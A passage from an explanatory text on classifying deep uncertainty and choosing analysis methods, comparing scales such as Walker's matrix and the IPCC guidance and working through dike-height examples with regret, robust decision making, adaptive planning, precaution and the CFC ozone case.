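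Spiegelhalter and Riesch's levels are not ordered by severity. An analyst may have good probabilities for rival models but none for a single event, such as a climate law passing. *Types of uncertainty*, a paper on decision theory, accordingly treats the object of uncertainty and its severity as separate dimensions. Unknown inadequacy resembles total ignorance, but events, parameters and models are closer to the locations in the 2003 matrix than to its levels.

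### Grading by how precise a statement can be

The IPCC grades its findings by what its authors can responsibly write. Its earlier guidance defined levels of confidence as chances of being right, with "low confidence" meaning about 2 in 10. According to Understanding Uncertainty, a website on risk, a review by the InterAcademy Council found that the panel's working groups had not used the guidance consistently. The choice between stating confidence and stating likelihood sometimes looked arbitrary.

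The panel's guidance note of 2010 separated the two. Confidence became a verbal rating, from very low to very high, which depends on the quality of the evidence and on how far it agrees. Likelihood remained a probability, with "likely" meaning a chance of at least 66 per cent. The note then distinguishes six situations:

- A: the processes are poorly known or nobody can measure them, so authors only describe the evidence and the agreement.
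- B: authors know the direction of a change but not its size.
- C: they can give an order of magnitude.
- D: they can give a range.
- E: they can give a likelihood for an event or a range of outcomes.
- F: they can give a whole probability distribution.

According to the note, confidence should be high at E and F. Spiegelhalter and Riesch stress that even then, every probability depends on assumptions that may be inadequate.

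The guidance covers some cases that the other scales miss. For example, an author may be sure that a collapse of the ice cliffs would raise sea level but have no idea by how much. She cannot list the possible amounts, let alone rank them, yet she knows more than someone who can only say that a surprise is possible. Her case fits situation B in the guidance, but none of the numbered scales has a level for it.

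The guidance is weaker on disagreement, because the people writing a chapter have to agree on one wording. According to Curry (2011), van der Sluijs and others object that the panel's pursuit of consensus gives dissent too little exposure. The two glaciologists, for example, might settle on "low confidence", and a minister reading it would not learn that one had put the chance at 20 per cent and the other at 70.

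### The scales side by side

None of these scales has replaced the original. *Calibration, Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis of Complex Ecological Models*, a review, still classifies uncertainty by location, level and nature, the three dimensions set out in 2003. An analyst who reads across several fields therefore has to translate between scales.

The analyst in the earlier example runs her dike model with and without collapsing ice cliffs. She cannot say which run is likelier, and she suspects the ice may do something that neither run includes. The right-hand column of the table shows where the two runs and her suspicion fall on each scale. The two runs count as deep uncertainty in Kwakkel and colleagues' scale and in the encyclopedia entry, but not in the 2019 book. She should therefore write down what she can and cannot do, as well as the name of the level.

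In the table, a dash means a scale has no separate level, and a tilde (~) marks a rough match. The table omits level 1, which concerns whether someone measures their doubt at all. It also omits the panel's situations B and C, which have no equivalent in the other scales.

| Scale | Can give probabilities | Can rank | Can list but not rank | Knows of a gap but cannot list | Unaware of the gap | The Antarctic ice |
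|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues, 2003 | Statistical uncertainty | — | Scenario uncertainty | Recognized ignorance | Total ignorance | Runs: scenario uncertainty. Suspicion: recognized ignorance |
| Kwakkel and colleagues | 2, shallow | 3, medium | 4, deep | 5, recognized ignorance | Absolute ignorance, unnumbered | Runs: 4, deep. Suspicion: 5 |
| Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel | 2 | 3 | 4, deep | 5, deep | Total ignorance, unnumbered | Runs: 4, deep. Suspicion: 5, deep |
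| Marchau and colleagues | 2 | — | 3 if few; 4a, deep, if many | 4b, deep | Total ignorance, unnumbered | Runs: 3, not deep. Suspicion: 4b, deep |
| Oehmen and Kwakkel | Risk | — | Uncertainty | — | Ignorance | Runs: uncertainty. Suspicion: ~ ignorance |
| Spiegelhalter and Riesch | ~ Event, parameter or model | — | ~ Model | ~ Acknowledged inadequacy | Unknown inadequacy | Runs: model. Suspicion: acknowledged inadequacy |
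| IPCC guidance, 2010 | E and F | — | ~ D | ~ A | — | Runs: ~ D, a range with low confidence. Suspicion: ~ A |

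## Methods for statistical and scenario uncertainty

Many of the people who built scales of uncertainty think the level should determine the analyst's method: statistics where she has grounds for probabilities, scenarios where she can only list possibilities, and something else where she cannot even do that. The 2003 paper by Walker and colleagues gave her little help in choosing a method, even if she filled in its whole matrix. Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006), in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*, objected that Walker and colleagues wanted to improve how people manage uncertainty but linked none of their classes to a method of analysis.

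They also object that a matrix with separate entries encourages people to assume that uncertainties simply add up, which they often don't. A dike with half a metre to spare will survive 40 centimetres of sea-level rise or 40 centimetres of sinking, but not both. They further object that the scale goes straight from statistics to scenarios, although several methods lie in between. An analyst without a probability distribution may still be able to put bounds on a quantity, or sort its values into possible, doubtful and impossible.

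Six of the paper's seven authors replied in the same issue of the journal. In *Response to “To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined”*, Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues (2006) agreed that uncertainties can amplify or dampen one another and that somebody has to work out how. But they considered this a separate task from identifying and communicating uncertainties, which they had designed the matrix to do. For methods, they pointed to the guidance that assessors at the Dutch environmental agency were already using, which combines the matrix with a checklist and a set of tools. They therefore conceded the objection as it applied to the paper itself, but the guidance, whose first volumes appeared in 2003, supplies much of what Norton and colleagues found missing.

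### The Dutch guidance and its tools

An assessor at the agency starts with a checklist of six items: how the team has framed the problem, whom it has involved, which indicators it uses, how good the available knowledge is, which uncertainties matter, and how it will communicate them. Under the fifth item in the second edition, *Guidance for uncertainty assessment and communication* (Petersen, Janssen and colleagues, 2013), the team states whether it has a clear picture of the relative importance of statistical uncertainty, scenario uncertainty and recognized ignorance. A team that is unsure goes on to a longer questionnaire and to the matrix. Van der Sluijs and colleagues then have the assessor list each uncertainty with the best tool for it.

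For the right-hand side of the list, the assessor consults a tool catalogue that van der Sluijs and colleagues published in 2004. It assigns tools to each combination of location and level. The entries for two of the locations are, in simplified form:

| Location | Statistical uncertainty | Scenario uncertainty | Recognized ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and parameters | Sensitivity analysis, error propagation, Monte Carlo analysis, expert elicitation | Scenario analysis, expert elicitation | Scenario analysis, pedigree, quality checks, validation, expert elicitation |
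| Model structure | Sensitivity analysis, runs of several models, model comparison, quality checklist, expert elicitation | Scenario analysis, runs of several models | Pedigree, quality checklist, model comparison, validation |

The levels share many tools. In their table, van der Sluijs and colleagues list expert elicitation for inputs at all three levels. In this method, analysts ask specialists for estimates, often as probabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the group's view that nobody can specify even a degree of belief at the scenario level. They warn against reading the table too strictly, so it is better to use the level as a guide to which tools to try first.

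Many analysts start with statistics whatever the level of uncertainty. Knol, Petersen and colleagues report that analysts estimating how much ill health the environment causes commonly deal with statistical uncertainty in inputs and parameters but do not always state their other uncertainties and assumptions.

### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

The simplest statistical tool is the confidence interval. Suppose the highest tide of each year averages 2.40 metres over 100 successive years, with a standard deviation (a measure of scatter) of 0.30 metres. Dividing 0.30 by the square root of 100 gives the standard error of the average, 0.03 metres. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 2.34 to 2.46 metres. If an analyst calculated intervals this way from many such records, about 95 in 100 would contain the true average. Halving the width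 of the interval takes four times as many years of data.

An analyst can also bound the rate of an event that has never happened. Suppose engineers have closed a storm barrier's gate 300 times without a failure. If the gate fails with probability *p* at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is very close to 1 per cent. A gate with a higher failure rate would therefore produce this record less than one time in twenty. In general, *n* trials without a failure bound the rate at about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

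The rule does not hold when the trials are not independent. Suppose the engineers made 100 closures on each of three days, and that anything that jams the gate jams it all day. They then have three independent trials rather than 300, and the bound rises from 1 to 63 per cent. Undetected failures also raise the bound. If all 300 trials are independent but inspectors catch only half of all failures, it doubles from 1 to 2 per cent.

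The trials must also resemble the occasions that matter. Closures in calm water give no bound on failures in a storm, and closures on ordinary days give none on failures caused by a saboteur who chooses when to act. Bounding a low rate also takes many trials. To bound the yearly chance of a flood at 1 in 10,000 by this rule alone, the Dutch would need 30,000 years without a flood, so Van Dantzig had to extrapolate from tide heights instead.

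### Propagating errors through a model

An outcome usually depends on several uncertain numbers, whose errors the analyst has to combine. For a product, she squares the relative errors, adds them up and takes the square root. If the yearly chance of a flood is uncertain by 20 per cent and the value of the polder by 10 per cent, the expected yearly loss is uncertain by about 22 per cent. Valuing the polder perfectly would reduce this only to 20 per cent, so the government would do better to spend its research money on estimating the chance of a flood.

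Van der Sluijs and colleagues take the conditions for this shortcut from the IPCC's advice on greenhouse-gas inventories: each standard deviation should be less than 30 per cent of the mean, and the errors should follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and be unrelated to one another. These conditions can easily fail in estimates of how much a higher dike reduces the chance of a flood. Suppose the government adds 2.5 metres, and the chance halves with every 25 centimetres, give or take 2 centimetres. If it halves every 25 centimetres, it falls to 1/1,024 of its old value. If it halves every 23 centimetres, it falls to about 1/1,870, and if it halves every 27, to only about 1/610. The chance of a flood could be further above the central estimate than below it, so a single plus-or-minus figure would mislead.

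Monte Carlo analysis can handle errors of any shape. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. She gives each uncertain input and parameter a probability distribution, and states which of them tend to vary together.
2. The computer draws one value at random from each distribution.
3. It runs the model with those values and records the result.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, typically thousands of times.
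5. The analyst sorts the results. The range that holds the middle 95 per cent is her interval for the outcome.

The first step is the hard one because analysts usually know neither the distributions nor the correlations well. The correlations can matter most. Two sections of dike that each fail in one year out of 100 will both fail in one year out of 10,000 if their failures are independent, but in one year out of 100 if the same storms break both. Van der Sluijs and colleagues also complain of results reported to more digits than the underlying guesses justify, and of software so easy to use that a badly designed study looks professional. Several packages of the time gave wrong results on computers set to use a decimal comma, as Dutch ones normally are.

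Some analysts run one Monte Carlo simulation inside another to separate lack of knowledge from variability. In the outer loop, the computer draws a value for a fixed but poorly known quantity, such as the steepness *a*. In the inner loop, it draws many years of storms and calculates the chance of a flood for that value of *a*. If this chance varies widely between outer draws, better knowledge of *a* would narrow the range. If it hardly changes, the remaining uncertainty comes from the weather, and research into *a* would be of little use.

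An analyst can even include doubt about the model's structure by adding a switch that selects different forms of the model in different runs. For van Dantzig's model, a switch could choose between his two selections of storms, which gave halving steps of 21 and 25 centimetres. She then has to decide how often to use each selection. Van der Sluijs and colleagues mention a uniform distribution, which here means equal odds. Unless she has grounds for that choice, she has turned scenario uncertainty into statistical uncertainty by assumption, and nobody who sees only the final interval could tell.

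### Finding out which numbers matter

Sensitivity analysis shows how strongly a model's result responds to each input. In the local version, the analyst changes one input a little and holds the rest constant. This takes few model runs but misses any interaction between inputs. She could test sea-level rise and sinking separately on the dike with half a metre to spare and conclude that neither is dangerous, even if together they would exceed that margin.

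In a global analysis, the analyst varies every input over its full range. For models with many inputs, the tool catalogue recommends a method by the statistician Max Morris. The computer runs the model with a random set of values, then changes one input at a time, keeping each earlier change and rerunning the model after each new one, until it has changed them all. It repeats this for 5 to 15 starting points. With 20 inputs and 10 starting points, that makes 210 runs, far fewer than a full Monte Carlo analysis usually needs. The average change in the result when an input changes measures how much that input matters. If the changes differ a lot between starting points, the input's effect is nonlinear or depends on the other inputs, though the method does not distinguish between the two.

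Sensitivity analysis does not require probabilities, so it remains useful when the analyst has none. Van der Sluijs and colleagues suggest first varying every input from half to double its best estimate, to avoid spending time on exact ranges for inputs that barely affect the result. They also plot each parameter's contribution to the spread of the result against its pedigree score. The model most needs work on parameters with a large contribution and a weak pedigree, since a weak pedigree does little harm when the contribution is small.

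Error propagation, Monte Carlo and sensitivity analysis share one pitfall in the catalogue, which is that the analyst forgets that the model's structure and boundaries are assumptions. According to Marchau and colleagues, for example, most forecasts of passenger traffic through the Channel Tunnel left out competition from low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry companies. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than the forecasters had predicted. Narrower intervals around the forecasts would have made the forecasters more confident without making the forecasts more accurate.

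### Scenario analysis

Such failures are the main reason the deep-uncertainty school, which includes Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Jan Kwakkel and Vincent Marchau, wants different methods for the deeper levels. Marchau and colleagues quote the policy analyst E. S. Quade, who ranked stochastic uncertainties "among the least of our worries" because uncertainty about the state of the world and about human behaviour far outweighs them. At their second level, analysts compare expected outcomes. At the third, analysts look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across a few scenarios. At the fourth, Marchau and colleagues prefer adaptive plans, which people change as events unfold, to predicting first and then acting.

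To build scenarios, a team describes the present situation, picks the forces most likely to change it and writes a few storylines about how they might develop. In one approach from the tool catalogue, a panel of experts and interested parties drafts the storylines, modellers turn them into numbers and run them, and the panel revises the storylines based on the results. The two groups repeat this until they have an acceptable draft.

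Van der Sluijs and colleagues list several problems with scenarios. Readers shown four scenarios may conclude that only four futures are possible. If the number of scenarios is odd, they may assume the middle one is the most likely. Scenarios also tend to reflect what people already expect and often leave out surprises. Marchau and colleagues cite research that similarly found that scenario writers tend to stay close to business as usual and rarely consider abrupt breaks.

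### Three dikes and three futures

Suppose that a government can build a low, medium or high dike, at a cost of 1, 2 or 4 (in hundreds of millions of euros, say), and that the sea may rise by 0.3, 0.8 or 1.5 metres. With the low dike, floods cause damage of 4 if the sea rises by 0.8 metres and 12 if it rises by 1.5 metres. With the medium dike, floods cause damage of 6 if the sea rises by 1.5 metres and none otherwise. The high dike prevents all damage. The table shows the sum of building costs and damage.

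| Dike | Total cost at 0.3 m | Total cost at 0.8 m | Total cost at 1.5 m | Expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 5 | 13 | 3.0 | 9 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.3 | 4 |
| High | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 3 |

The expected costs assume that the three futures have probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The medium dike costs 2 with a probability of 0.95 and 8 with a probability of 0.05, so its expected cost is 2.3, the lowest of the three options. An analyst with good grounds for those probabilities would recommend the medium dike.

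Without probabilities, the analyst might use minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1951. The regret of a dike in a given future is the difference between its cost and that of the best dike for that future. If the sea rises by 0.3 metres, the low dike is best at a cost of 1, and the high dike has a regret of 3 because it costs 4. If the sea rises by 1.5 metres, the high dike is best at a cost of 4, and the medium dike has a regret of 4. The analyst finds the largest regret for each dike and picks the dike for which it is smallest. Here she picks the high dike, whose largest regret is 3, compared with 4 for the medium dike.

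The two rules give different answers because minimax regret does not account for how likely each future is. If the worst case has probability *q*, the medium dike costs 2 + 6*q* on average, so the high dike, at 4, is cheaper only if *q* exceeds one third. A government that knows the worst case has a 5 per cent chance would waste 1.7 on average by following minimax regret. Defenders of the rule can answer that at the scenario level nobody knows this probability.

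The threshold of one third is still useful if the analyst can rank a rise of 1.5 metres as the least likely of the three. Its probability then cannot exceed one third, so the medium dike costs no more on average than the high one.

Minimax regret is only one measure of robustness. *Supporting DMDU* (Kwakkel and Haasnoot, 2019), a comparison of methods for deep uncertainty, also mentions minimax, which ranks plans by their worst outcome, and the domain criterion, which counts the futures in which a plan does acceptably well. Under minimax, the high dike is best. Under the domain criterion, the result depends on the highest total cost the government will accept. If that limit is 4, the high dike is acceptable in all three futures and the medium dike in two. If it is 3, the high dike is acceptable in none, while the medium dike is still acceptable in two. Because the choice of measure can change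 which plan looks best, an analyst who calls a plan robust has to say which measure they used.

### Robust decision making

In robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues proposed in 2006, an analyst uses a computer model to test a plan against a very large number of possible futures. The analyst varies the uncertain numbers in many combinations and, if there are rival forms of the model, tests the plan under those too. The next step is to find what the futures where the plan fails have in common, revise the plan to deal with them, and test it again. Kwakkel and Haasnoot describe each run as a what-if experiment rather than a prediction, since it shows how the system would behave if one particular set of assumptions were true. They want a computer to run these experiments because people reason badly about systems with delays and feedbacks.

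In this example, the first plan is the medium dike. The sea may rise by 0 to 2 metres, and the polder may be worth between half and double the estimate. Damage begins once the rise passes 0.8 metres, grows steadily from there and is proportional to the polder's value. The government regards any total cost above 5 as a failure. At the estimated value, the plan fails if the sea rises by more than 1.15 metres. If the polder is worth twice as much, the plan fails at just under 1 metre, and if it is worth half as much, only above 1.5 metres. The plan is therefore most vulnerable to a large sea-level rise combined with a high polder value. An analyst who varied only the polder's value and held the sea-level rise at 0.8 metres would find no failures.

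She might now put the medium dike on a wider base, so that a later government can raise it to the height of the high one. If the base costs an extra 0.5 now and the raising costs another 2, spent only if the sea is heading for 1.5 metres, the total is 2.5 in the two milder futures and 4.5 in the worst. The largest regret falls to 1.5, half that of the high dike. With the probabilities used earlier, the expected cost is 2.6, slightly more than for the plain medium dike. The wider base lowers the expected cost if the probability of the worst case is above one eighth. These figures hold only if someone notices the rising sea in time to raise the dike.

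An analyst who works this way uses probabilities only at the end, if at all. She asks the minister's advisers whether the probability of a 1.5-metre rise is greater than one in eight, and does not need an exact figure. People who disagree about the exact figure may still agree about that. This is what Kwakkel and Haasnoot mean when they write that such methods characterize uncertainties by their effect on the decision.

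The method is expensive, though, and Marchau and colleagues do not recommend it for every deep uncertainty. They expect the benefits of such approaches to exceed the costs when the uncertainty is deep, the planners have many options, and the system is complicated enough to surprise experts. The expense would probably be justified for planning a whole delta, with dikes, barriers, pumps and land that farmers could give up to the water, but hardly for choosing between three dike heights.

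### When the results depend on the list

Regret depends on which futures and options the analyst has listed. If she leaves out the rise of 1.5 metres, the largest regrets of the original three dikes become 3, 1 and 3, and minimax regret picks the medium one. Expected cost has the same weakness, since nobody can assign a probability to an unlisted future.

Adding an option can also change the result, even if nobody would choose it. Suppose the government could lease the land set aside for the dike to a developer instead of building one. It would earn 0.5 if the sea rose by 0.3 metres, but lose 8.5 at 0.8 metres and 19.5 at 1.5. The lease would be a terrible choice, with a largest regret of 15.5, but it would be the best option for the mildest future. This raises the high dike's largest regret from 3 to 4.5, while the medium dike's stays at 4. Minimax regret therefore now selects the medium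 dike over the high one, although neither dike has changed. Expected cost doesn't have this flaw, because adding the lease doesn't change either dike's average.

The results of robust decision making also depend on the list. With the polder at its estimated value, the medium dike fails in about 42 per cent of futures if the analyst samples sea-level rise evenly between 0 and 2 metres, but in 4 per cent if she samples only up to 1.2 metres. Both figures are shares of the futures she sampled, not probabilities of failure.

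In defence of the deep-uncertainty school, Kwakkel and Haasnoot point out that computers can examine far more cases than any scenario exercise, so the result depends less on which few futures somebody wrote down. Analysts can also have the computer search for better plans and for futures in which those plans fail. Kwakkel and Haasnoot want the analysis to help the people involved see the trade-offs, argue about them, and add options as they go, rather than dictate the right choice. The dike on a wider base came from such a revision, so it would be strange to count its absence from the first list against the method.

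The reply works well for numbers and combinations that the analyst might have overlooked. The dependence on the list is also easier to discover, because anyone can widen a range and run the model again. But the methods can still disagree. Kwakkel and Haasnoot cite a comparison in which robust decision making and economic optimization gave different results, and another in which two methods of finding robust plans produced substantially different plans. They favour combining methods, which seems sensible, though planners still have to decide between the answers.

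The reply is weakest when the analysis leaves out a whole mechanism. Schiphol's planners could have tried ten thousand rates of economic growth instead of three and still not have foreseen KLM's hub. Marchau and colleagues acknowledge this danger for the scenario methods of their third level, writing that the consequences might be large if the assumed range of futures turns out to be wrong.

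## Methods for recognized and total ignorance

An analyst who does not trust her list of futures can still list what her plan takes for granted, since she can read the plan. RAND, an American research institute, turned this idea into a method for the US Army as the Cold War ended, when planning for one most likely future had stopped making sense. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, define an assumption as a claim about the future that underlies a plan. They count it as important if the plan would have to change significantly should the claim prove false. Their method has five steps, shown here for the medium dike:

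1. The planners list the important assumptions, for example that the sea will rise by no more than 0.8 metres, that the clay in the dike will stay sound and that later governments will pay for upkeep.
2. They ask which of these could plausibly fail during the dike's life, and in how many ways.
3. For each one that could fail, they choose a signpost, an event or measurement that clearly shows the assumption becoming more or less secure.
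4. They look for shaping actions, which make the failure less likely (or more likely, if it would be welcome). A maintenance fund that later governments cannot raid would be one.
5. They look for hedging actions, which prepare for the failure. To find them, they imagine a world in which the assumption has already failed and plan again from there.

Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find, and Dewar and colleagues expect them to be the most useful. In a draft of army doctrine they found 23 assumptions, eight unstated, including the belief that American long-range weapons would be effective. To learn how such beliefs might fail, they asked 16 people at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine waking after sleeping for thirty years. Each person could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the army now did. The questions showed which changes the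 participants thought possible without requiring them to predict anything.

Planners can also detect that an assumption is failing without having imagined the cause, if they monitor the assumption itself. Schiphol's planners assumed that passenger numbers would follow national income. If they had written that down, they could have compared the two every year, and a widening gap would have shown them that the link was breaking, even if nobody had yet thought of KLM's hub.

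The planners would still have had to notice the assumption. Dewar and colleagues concede that planners cannot know when their list of assumptions is complete, but expect it to grow with each round of planning. In the subtitle of his later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar promises only to reduce "avoidable surprises".

Good signposts are also hard to find. One United Nations intervention hardly proves that the organization is replacing the United States as the world's policeman, and Dewar and colleagues doubt that even seven in a row would settle it. They give a clearer example from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering an expensive platform for the Troll gas field. The plan assumed that gas prices would hold, which depended partly on an informal European limit of 35 per cent on the Soviet share of the market. Shell's planners therefore listed Soviet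 politicians and economists whose rise might signal a thaw. The list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist he brought to Moscow as his chief adviser in 1985. This is a single success reported afterwards, so it cannot show how often signposts mislead. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing can prove a planning method in the short term, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful, which is a lenient test.

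### Adaptive plans and the dike that can grow

Walker and colleagues borrow a contrast between Captain Cook, who could chart his voyage round the world years ahead, and Lewis and Clark, who knew they would meet forks in the road while crossing the American West but did not know where. Travellers in Lewis and Clark's position need a robust plan or an adaptive one.

In the adaptive planning that Marchau and colleagues describe, planners give each signpost a trigger, which is a reading or event that leads them to carry out a response they have already prepared. In an illustrative plan for Schiphol, the airport makes better use of its existing runways immediately and designs a new one, but builds it only if a trigger is reached. The planners also prepare to convert the terminal in case KLM leaves, a danger they can list partly because KLM had already surprised their predecessors. If an event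 invalidates the whole plan, the planning team is supposed to reassess it from the beginning. The method therefore offers little for a surprise that nobody listed beyond noticing it early and thinking again, though the earlier work should make the second attempt faster.

The medium dike on a wider base is an adaptive plan of this kind. Suppose that engineers cut the extra cost of the base from 0.5 to 0.3. The dike then costs 2.3, plus 2 if a later government raises it. The result depends on the warning as well as on the sea:

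| Sea-level rise | Warning | Total cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | None, correctly | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 m | None, correctly | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 m | In time | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 m | Too late | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 m | False alarm | 4.3 | 3.3 |

If the warning always comes in time and is never false, the largest regret is 1.3, less than half the high dike's 3. If it can come too late, the largest regret is 4.3, which is worse than for the high dike or the plain medium one (4). The government therefore has to monitor the sea well, although it no longer has to predict it. A false alarm leads to a regret of 3.3, which is lower than for a late warning but still higher than the largest regret with the high dike. Under minimax regret, a government that can rule out neither mistake should therefore build the high dike.

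Leaving false alarms aside, the wider base is worth its price on average if the probability of the worst case multiplied by the probability of a timely warning exceeds 7.5 per cent. If the worst case has a probability of 10 per cent, the probability of a timely warning must exceed 75 per cent.

A trigger also has to leave time to act. Suppose raising the dike takes 15 years, the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year, and damage begins above 0.8 metres. The trigger can then be no higher than 0.65 metres. But if collapsing ice speeds the rise to 3 centimetres a year just as the sea reaches that mark, the builders have only five years. The trigger therefore depends on an assumption about the rate of rise, and that assumption belongs on the planners' list with its own signpost. Somebody also has to keep reading the gauges for decades, under governments that could each save a little money by neglecting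 them.

### Margins, reversible steps and precaution

A safety margin can protect against an unknown cause without any warning, but only if that cause acts through a quantity the engineers have already allowed for. A dike built half a metre higher than the calculation requires protects against half a metre of extra water from any cause, including causes nobody has thought of, but the added height doesn't help if the dike deteriorates from inside.

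Planners can also prefer reversible steps. A government that keeps the land behind a dike empty can permit houses later, but it could hardly remove a town. Like the raisable dike, reversible steps depend on monitoring, because someone has to discover a mistake while there is still time to undo it.

Research is worth funding when the ignorance is reducible and the answer will arrive before the decision is final. A ten-year study of ice cliffs could help a government that still has to decide whether to raise its dike, but not one that has just built a high dike. Since nobody can be sure beforehand that the ignorance is reducible, funding the research is partly a gamble.

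Sometimes the cautious step is to stop an activity altogether. Under the precautionary principle, governments may act against a possible harm before scientists have proved it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the history of environmental surprises that Harremoës helped to write, matches actions to states of knowledge:

- Prevention deals with known risks, such as asbestos dust.
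- Precautionary prevention deals with harms that people can name but whose probability they do not know, such as bacteria resistant to antibiotics.
- Precaution deals with ignorance, and means looking for surprises early and limiting the damage they can do.

The harder question is how much evidence a government should require before it acts. The agency describes standards running from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the criminal court's "beyond reasonable doubt", and argues that the choice should depend on the losses from each kind of mistake. Suppose that banning a chemical causes a loss of 1 and that permitting it causes a loss of 20 if it turns out to be harmful. The ban has the smaller average loss once the chance of harm exceeds 5 per cent. A government that waited for proof beyond reasonable doubt would permit the chemical even if it thought harm 80 per cent likely. Under recognized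 ignorance nobody has such a percentage, but the example still shows that a high standard of proof reduces the risk of a needless ban by increasing the risk of permitting a harmful chemical.

The agency counts lost innovation and lost lines of research among the drawbacks of precaution. Precaution also needs a specific reason, because the mere possibility that a new refrigerant might do unknown harm is an equally strong objection to whatever people would use instead.

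### A number for kinds nobody has seen

An analyst can sometimes estimate how often surprises will occur without knowing what they will be. Suppose a Dutch water board has logged 200 incidents on its dikes and sorted them by kind, such as seepage, burrowing animals and collisions with ships. Twelve kinds occur only once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is then about 12/200, or 6 per cent, according to the Good–Turing estimate. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

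The estimate can be justified by removing each incident from the log in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 199. For exactly 12 of the 200, it does not. Each of those 12 would have surprised someone who had seen all the others, and the water board is in nearly the same position before its next incident. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one new kind among the next ten incidents is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46 per cent.

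The estimate assumes that incidents are independent, that the process behind them does not change, and that the board records every kind with equal care. A log from the old climate is therefore of little use for judging dikes in a much warmer one. The estimate also depends on how a clerk sorts the incidents. If the clerk merges the twelve kinds that occurred only once into six pairs, no kind occurs exactly once and the estimate drops to zero, although the dikes have not changed.

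The estimate also doesn't measure severity. A mole and a collapsed dike each add one to the count, so the 6 per cent could consist entirely of nuisances or include a catastrophe. The worst hazards may be missing from such logs, either because they do damage for decades before anyone notices or because nobody would survive the first occurrence to record it.

### Why nobody can aim at an unknown danger

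No method can target a particular danger while everyone using the method is totally ignorant of it. To target a danger, a person must first say at least roughly which danger she means. By then she knows of a gap in her knowledge, so she has moved from total ignorance of the danger to recognized ignorance or better.

The tables used in decision theory have the same limit. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that anyone who draws up such a table has already assumed that it covers every contingency that matters to the choice. An analyst might add a column headed "something else" to the table for the three dikes. But she can fill in the medium dike's cost in that column only by imagining something in particular, and then the column no longer stands for what she has failed to imagine.

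A practical consequence of the definition of total ignorance is that no agency can check what share of its unknown dangers its precautions cover.

The argument still leaves two options. People can search without knowing what they will find, and a successful search moves a danger up the scale. A measure can also protect against a danger it was not designed for, because many different causes lead to the same few kinds of damage. For example, a pump removes water from a polder regardless of how the water got in.

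### General measures

Oehmen and Kwakkel use "resilience" to mean a system's ability to keep providing critical functions through unforeseen changes. Ideally, it would cover any change, but in practice somebody has to decide what to spend money on, which Oehmen and Kwakkel admit leads to "a not-quite-general preparedness". For example, a polder with pumps, boats and stores of food is ready for many unknown causes of flooding but few unknown diseases.

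Like the pump, spare capacity is useful regardless of what caused the need for it. But it costs money even in years when nothing happens, and it fails if one event disables both the reserve and the equipment in use.

Diversity does not always reduce the average damage from hidden flaws. Suppose that every refrigerant has the same small chance of a hidden flaw. If four refrigerants share the market equally and damage is proportional to use, a flawed one does a quarter of the damage that a single dominant one would do, but there are four chances of a flaw, so the average damage is the same. Diversity lowers the average when damage grows faster than use. If doubling the use of a refrigerant quadruples the damage, each flawed one does only a sixteenth of the damage, and the average falls to a quarter. Diversity also lets users of a flawed refrigerant switch to another that is already on sale.

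Limits on exposure cap the loss. If inner dikes divide a polder into four equal parts, a single breach floods only a quarter of it, whatever its cause, though a surge that tops all the dikes still floods everything. Farmers would reasonably object to the land the dikes take up, because the loss of land is certain and the benefit depends on a disaster that may never come. Limiting exposure requires the least knowledge of the general measures, but someone still has to decide what to limit.

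Broad surveillance and outside reviewers make it more likely that somebody notices a danger. Dewar and colleagues consider inside knowledge crucial for listing an organization's assumptions, but they think outsiders are almost better at imagining what could change. Somebody still has to interpret the readings that surveillance produces.

### The case of CFCs

CFCs, the refrigerants that had replaced ammonia because they seemed safe, are a hard test for all these measures because a scientist who measured them and considered whether they were dangerous saw nothing to worry about. In 1971 James Lovelock, a British scientist, reported finding them in the open air. Christie (2009), in *Molina and Rowland*, describes the detector Lovelock had helped to develop, which could measure a few parts per trillion, and his suggestion that CFCs might serve as markers for winds. Two years later Lovelock wrote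 in *Nature* that they posed "no conceivable hazard", which he later found to be completely wrong, according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*.

Lovelock's finding, according to a Macmillan textbook, caught the attention of Sherwood Rowland, a chemist in California, who wondered what became of a compound that nothing near the ground destroys. In 1974 he and Mario Molina proposed an answer. The stability that had made CFCs attractive also lets them drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle of reactions that ends by releasing the chlorine, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation, and NOAA, the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, lists skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage among the effects of losing it.

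The proposal moved the hazard from total ignorance to scenario uncertainty in one step. Scientists could now describe a mechanism and its possible outcomes, but nobody had tested it in the stratosphere, so they had no sound basis for assigning probabilities to those outcomes. Over the next decade, as *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013) recounts, they measured the build-up of CFCs and confirmed that the compounds broke down in the stratosphere and destroyed ozone.

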